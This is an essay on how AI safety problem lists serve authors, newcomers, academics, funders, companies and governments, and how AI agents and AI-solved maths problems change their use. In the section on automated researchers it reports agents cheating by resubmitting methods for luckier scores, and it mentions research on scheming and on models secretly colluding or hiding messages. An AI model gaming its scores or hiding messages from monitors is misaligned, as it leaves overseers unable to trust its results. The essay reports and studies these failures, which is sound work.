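Subfield lists mostly help people who already know which area they want to work in or fund, while field-wide surveys help people who are still choosing.

| Reader | What a subfield list gives | What a field-wide survey gives | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Credit for defining a problem, and influence over who works on it | Influence over how people divide up the field | Two authors of the cooperative AI list became trustees of the foundation that funds the subject |
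| Newcomers | Projects and background reading in one area | Help in choosing an area | Experienced researchers say an interpretability list helped people get started |
| Academics from other fields | Problems that suit their training | An overview of what worries safety researchers | A few grants, but no good counts |
| Funders | Detailed topics for a call for proposals | A way to compare areas | A 2026 funding agenda cites two of the lists |
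| AI companies | Outside help, and targets for automated research | A check for risks they have overlooked | One company has published a list for outsiders, and its staff have tested AI agents on defined problems |
| Governments | Technical tools to commission or require | Priorities across many risks | Very little |

### What 44 names show

People who write a subfield list can influence what others work on and what funders pay for. *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, a 2026 research agenda from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, cites both the cooperative AI list and the multi-agent risk report for the claim that interacting AI systems bring distinct risks even when each one seems aligned. Its research questions also include how to measure coerciveness, which was in the cooperative AI list in 2020, and how to detect collusion. It cites other papers for both, so the lists may have mattered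 less than the research they summarised.

Like the technical governance list, the multi-agent report says that authorship doesn't imply endorsement of every claim. Still, 44 people contributed to the report and were willing to be associated with it, and specialists in several subjects probably had a chance to object to mistakes. But a reader can't tell how many of them support a particular research direction, or whether they think collusion matters more than miscoordination.

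Some shorter lists are clearer about this. Veronica Gordi's *List of lists of project ideas in AI Safety* (2025) quotes the introduction to one by Redwood Research staff, who say that every project on it excites at least one Redwood researcher. That is a low bar, but readers know what it is. People who compile long lists could ask each contributor to rate the problems separately and publish how much the ratings differed, as Gekker and colleagues did for their AI security projects.

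### Too many lists for newcomers

Having many lists probably helps newcomers who have chosen an area and confuses those who haven't. The best evidence that lists help comes from the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In an introduction that Gordi quotes, the team wrote that earlier lists, such as Neel Nanda's 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability, had been "very useful for people breaking into the field". This is the view of established researchers, but they would have met many of the people who used the lists to enter the field.

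The team also thought Nanda's list was out of date after a year and a half, and in July 2024 Nanda added a note saying he no longer recommended it as a source of problems to work on. The list didn't mention sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into simpler parts and had become one of the more interesting areas of research. An expert would have spotted the gap, but a newcomer who found the list without the note could have spent months on a question that experts had lost interest in.

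Gordi dealt with this partly by leaving out most material from before 2024. Her collection covers evaluations, governance, interpretability, unlearning, multi-agent security and several smaller subjects. She asked readers to help estimate the length and difficulty of each linked project, and planned to do this herself later. Without those estimates, a beginner has trouble comparing the entries. According to one guide to evaluations, newcomers can start with minimal background knowledge. According to another entry, on a mathematical model of an ideal agent called AIXI, nearly all the problems require further reading even for people with strong mathematics. One group in the collection, Timaeus, does tag its projects by type and difficulty.

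Most of these lists don't show who is already working on what. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code makes it behave badly in general, decided not to keep such a record. They thought their follow-up questions were so open-ended that groups were unlikely to duplicate each other's work. That may be true of one short list, but someone choosing among hundreds of projects would want to know which ones were already finished.

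On LessWrong, Gordi's post had 6 points and no comments, while the introduction to Nanda's list had 108 points. Points measure what the forum's users liked, and many of them aren't newcomers, so this is weak evidence that the collection went unused. But people keep asking for something like it, and the answers tend to be more lists. In *List of good AI safety project ideas*, a LessWrong user asked for ideas to propose at work. One person replied with their own research agenda, and another with a website full of project ideas. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a regularly updated database of research questions with the latest progress on each. That would probably help newcomers more than another list, though somebody would need to be paid to maintain it.

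### A way in for other academics

Academics from other fields have often had trouble joining AI safety research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community with its own training programmes, funders and forums. David Krueger, who co-wrote the unlearning list, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". In 2023 he asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine learning conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy.

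A subfield list written as an ordinary academic paper removes some of these obstacles because it defines its terms, cites earlier work and lists people to contact. The technical governance list also sorts its problems by the reader's training. A field-wide survey is a better introduction for a linguist who wants to know what safety researchers worry about, but it will rarely describe a technique in enough detail for her to see that linguists have a better method.

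Access to models is harder to fix. Krueger said many researchers feel they have to join a company to study the most advanced systems. A list could help by marking which problems a university group can study with open-weight models, so that outsiders don't choose a project they can't finish.

Outsiders may be most useful before a list is finished. Transformer quotes a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with research from about 50 years ago on teaching language to apes. The critics who wrote it worry that a small, overlapping group of authors, all concerned about the same danger, will read too much into ambiguous behaviour. A psychologist who reads such a group's finished list will learn which questions the group considers open, but if she had helped write it, she could have said that one of them rests on a mistake.

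Transformer spoke mainly to people already in AI research and didn't ask anyone about problem lists. The publication also discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, although the article criticises the close ties between such funders and the people they support. The closest to direct evidence is the foundation's grant to a peace researcher at Uppsala University, on a question from the cooperative AI list, but this outside academic had funding as well as a list.

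### Funders who write the questions

Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation both publish the questions they want answered, but they use them differently. The Schmidt Sciences agenda resembles a field-wide survey, covering why models acquire unintended goals, how to test and change them, and how people can oversee systems that are more capable than they are or that interact with each other. Schmidt Sciences offers these questions as guidance and welcomes proposals that don't exactly match any of them, as long as they serve the purpose of the relevant section.

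The foundation's 2025 call is stricter. Applicants were told to submit proposals only on the listed areas, though someone with a good idea outside them could suggest it for a future call. The rule makes sense for an organisation with a narrow mission and typical grants of about £150,000, since staff would otherwise spend much of their time rejecting unsuitable proposals. But a researcher who thinks the foundation has overlooked the most important problem must first persuade it to change the list.

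A broad agenda can also leave topics out. The part of the Schmidt agenda about measurements and interventions has no question on unlearning, though the topic would fit there. A researcher could probably still apply, but would have to describe unlearning in the funder's terms, as a way to change what a model has learned.

When a funder also defines the problems, it is harder to tell whether anyone else finds them important. Researchers will use the funder's vocabulary to get grants, so the number of papers using it partly reflects the size of the budget. Few people will apply for money to show that the funder's central idea is wrong. There is also a risk that the people who shape the questions will be paid to answer them. The foundation lets its own advisers apply for grants and relies heavily on external reviewers to assess their applications.

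These problems are worse when a few funders dominate. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into groups working on the arrival of transformative AI, according to Transformer. Dan Hendrycks has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of grantmakers and the leaders of Anthropic, an AI company. Whether or not he is right about interpretability, a mistake in one funder's list could affect a large part of the field.

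There is still a good case for letting funders write lists. Every funder has preferences, and an applicant is better off knowing them. The foundation says its guidelines cover most of the reasons it rejects proposals, which could save applicants weeks of work. A specialist funder also sees many proposals and results, so it can learn which questions are badly worded and fix them in the next call. And funding makes a list more likely to prompt researchers to switch to a neglected problem together, which is sometimes necessary in Kitcher's model.

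The arrangement therefore seems reasonable as long as researchers can seek funding elsewhere. A specialist funder could also set aside perhaps a tenth of its budget for proposals outside its listed areas and ask independent reviewers to choose among them. If those projects turned out as well as those in its listed areas, the funder would have a reason to widen its list.

### Companies and governments

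AI companies can use a problem list to get help from outsiders. In 2025, Anthropic's alignment researchers published what they called a "tasting menu" of open problems. In the introduction, quoted by Gordi, they wrote that many researchers want to reduce catastrophic risks but don't know what developers would find useful. They also wrote that they wanted progress in many areas where they lacked the capacity to do the work. Outsiders learn what at least one developer might use, and Anthropic may get research it didn't have to pay for.

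Lists by outsiders are valuable because outsiders have more freedom to include problems that would embarrass an AI company. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers there before publication, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved. A company's own list may therefore omit embarrassing problems. However, outsiders may know less about which of these problems the company has already solved.

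Governments need to know which rules are technically possible. For example, many policymakers like the idea of watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated content so that people can identify it. According to the technical governance list, nobody knows whether current methods can do what policymakers want, or whether they will keep working as AI improves. A regulator could use that to decide what research to commission before writing a rule. A field-wide survey would be more useful to a minister deciding whether to fund watermarking or something else.

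There is little evidence that governments use the lists in this way. Staff at government AI safety institutes were among the more than 20 experts who contributed to Marius Hobbhahn's *100+ concrete projects and open problems in evals*, though not necessarily in an official capacity. A 2024 study of secret collusion recommended that the European Union's AI Office and the British and American institutes test models for the ability to hide messages. Neither example shows that a government changed its plans because of a list. Officials may be more likely to encounter the narrower lists through surveys that cite them, such as the Singapore Consensus.

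### Problems that a machine can work on

AI agents can now do some of the research, which changes who can use a well-specified problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents could mitigate ten known failures, including deception, jailbreaks, privacy violations and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Two of the three researchers were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8.

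For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open-weight model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and posted the result for the others to read. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

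Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap that a method closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which lowers the score for uneven progress. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.40, compared with 0.57 under an ordinary average. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

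The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top-scoring methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting new agents with a human idea didn't improve their results.

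The comparison favoured the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts. Because the scores were noisy, picking the highest one overstates how good the method is. Chen and colleagues accept this, and present the result as evidence for a division of work in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

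That division makes sense partly because the agents are cheap. Each cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the chips used for training. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks, so a university group could try something similar.

AI companies still have an advantage because only they can work on their own unreleased models. In an early test, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

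The most useful result for list writers may be that gains from optimising for a single benchmark didn't carry over to other tests. Naming one official test for a problem could therefore mislead automated researchers. In another experiment, the agents' score on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when they couldn't read each other's results, and from 29.4% to 20.7% without the survey of earlier research. Each figure comes from one run, so the differences may be luck. If they are real, fragmentation would slow down automated researchers too.

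The study can't show how agents would do on vaguer problems, because every failure in it already had several benchmarks. The benchmarks also only roughly predict how a model will behave in use, and Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result, but agents that tried harder to hide their cheating might have avoided detection more often.

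Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why the vaguer problems matter in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that important parts of alignment research are hard for people to check, so even if no AI system tries to sabotage the work, the result could look convincing and contain a serious mistake that nobody notices. The developers would then release a dangerous model, confident that it was safe. Dai's worry about legible problems could also become more pressing if agents quickly solve the problems that have good benchmarks.

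Unlearning falls between the two. Agents could easily optimise a model's resistance to relearning, but someone would first have to set the threshold that the unlearning list omits.

### Would researchers stop sharing problems?

AI companies have already taken up a well-known list of math problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician, began collecting Paul Erdős's questions on a website in 2023. By August 2025 he had nearly 1,000, and he added a comments section, where Wouter van Doorn, who worked in customer service, discussed a proof with Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians.

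In early 2026, AI companies realised that the site could serve as a benchmark. A team at Google DeepMind reported that its agent had solved nine of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each. The list also helped hobbyists solve problems with publicly available models, including some hobbyists who couldn't check the proofs themselves. But Noga Alon of Princeton University, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems during his career, stopped trying to solve them because he no longer saw any point.

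Tao's warning followed a September 2026 dispute over OpenAI's announcement that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the announcement raised questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. Gizmodo's *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough* says Tao posted his warning on the social network Mastodon in response to the controversy.

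Willison's blog (2026) reproduces two paragraphs of Tao's post. Tao wrote that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" could set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project had reached its full potential. He thought the incentives "may now be pointing" towards keeping promising research directions private, and that this would do serious long-term damage to mathematics. He didn't claim to have measured a change in behaviour. Kenh14's *Sợ AI cướp công, các nhà toán học hàng đầu thế giới*, a Vietnamese news report, says some mathematicians have begun to hide their ideas, but its account is second-hand.

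Other mathematicians were more hopeful, at least before the dispute. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at a conference in July. Many were optimistic about the near future, and some said AI had helped their research in limited ways.

The worry applies only partly to AI safety. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes an October lecture in which Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends in mathematics. In safety, the solution often matters more than how people reached it. If an agent finds a reliable way to remove a model's knowledge of chemical weapons, the public is safer even if no student learned anything from the search. People who write safety lists usually hope that somebody will rush to solve the problems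 on them.

Students in both fields still have careers to think about. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* recounts another of Tao's examples, in which the young mathematician Stadlmann published a proof about gaps between prime numbers. Within days, several AI companies announced numerically stronger results. Tao was relieved that she had published first. A doctoral student with a promising idea about unlearning would have the same reason to keep it quiet until the paper was ready, since someone else could publish first. In safety, that delay could leave people unprotected for longer.

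Quick answers are also harder to check in AI safety than in mathematics. On Christmas Day in 2025, two enthusiasts announced that an AI model had solved Erdős Problem 333. Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Mathematicians can often find such mistakes by reading the literature or having a computer check the proof. A training method that seems to stop deception might fail only in situations that nobody has tested, and other researchers may have moved on before anyone finds the failure because the problem looked solved.

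Safety researchers may run out of good tests before they run out of problems. Unlike a correct proof, a benchmark becomes less informative as developers train models to do well on it. Schmidt Sciences asks for evaluations that remain valid when people optimise for them, but nobody has a general way to build one. Until someone does, authors could publish their problems in full but give some of the test questions only to an independent evaluator. Funders could also pay junior researchers to look for flaws in automated solutions, so that a student whose problem an AI agent appeared to solve could still earn credit for showing that the solution was wrong.
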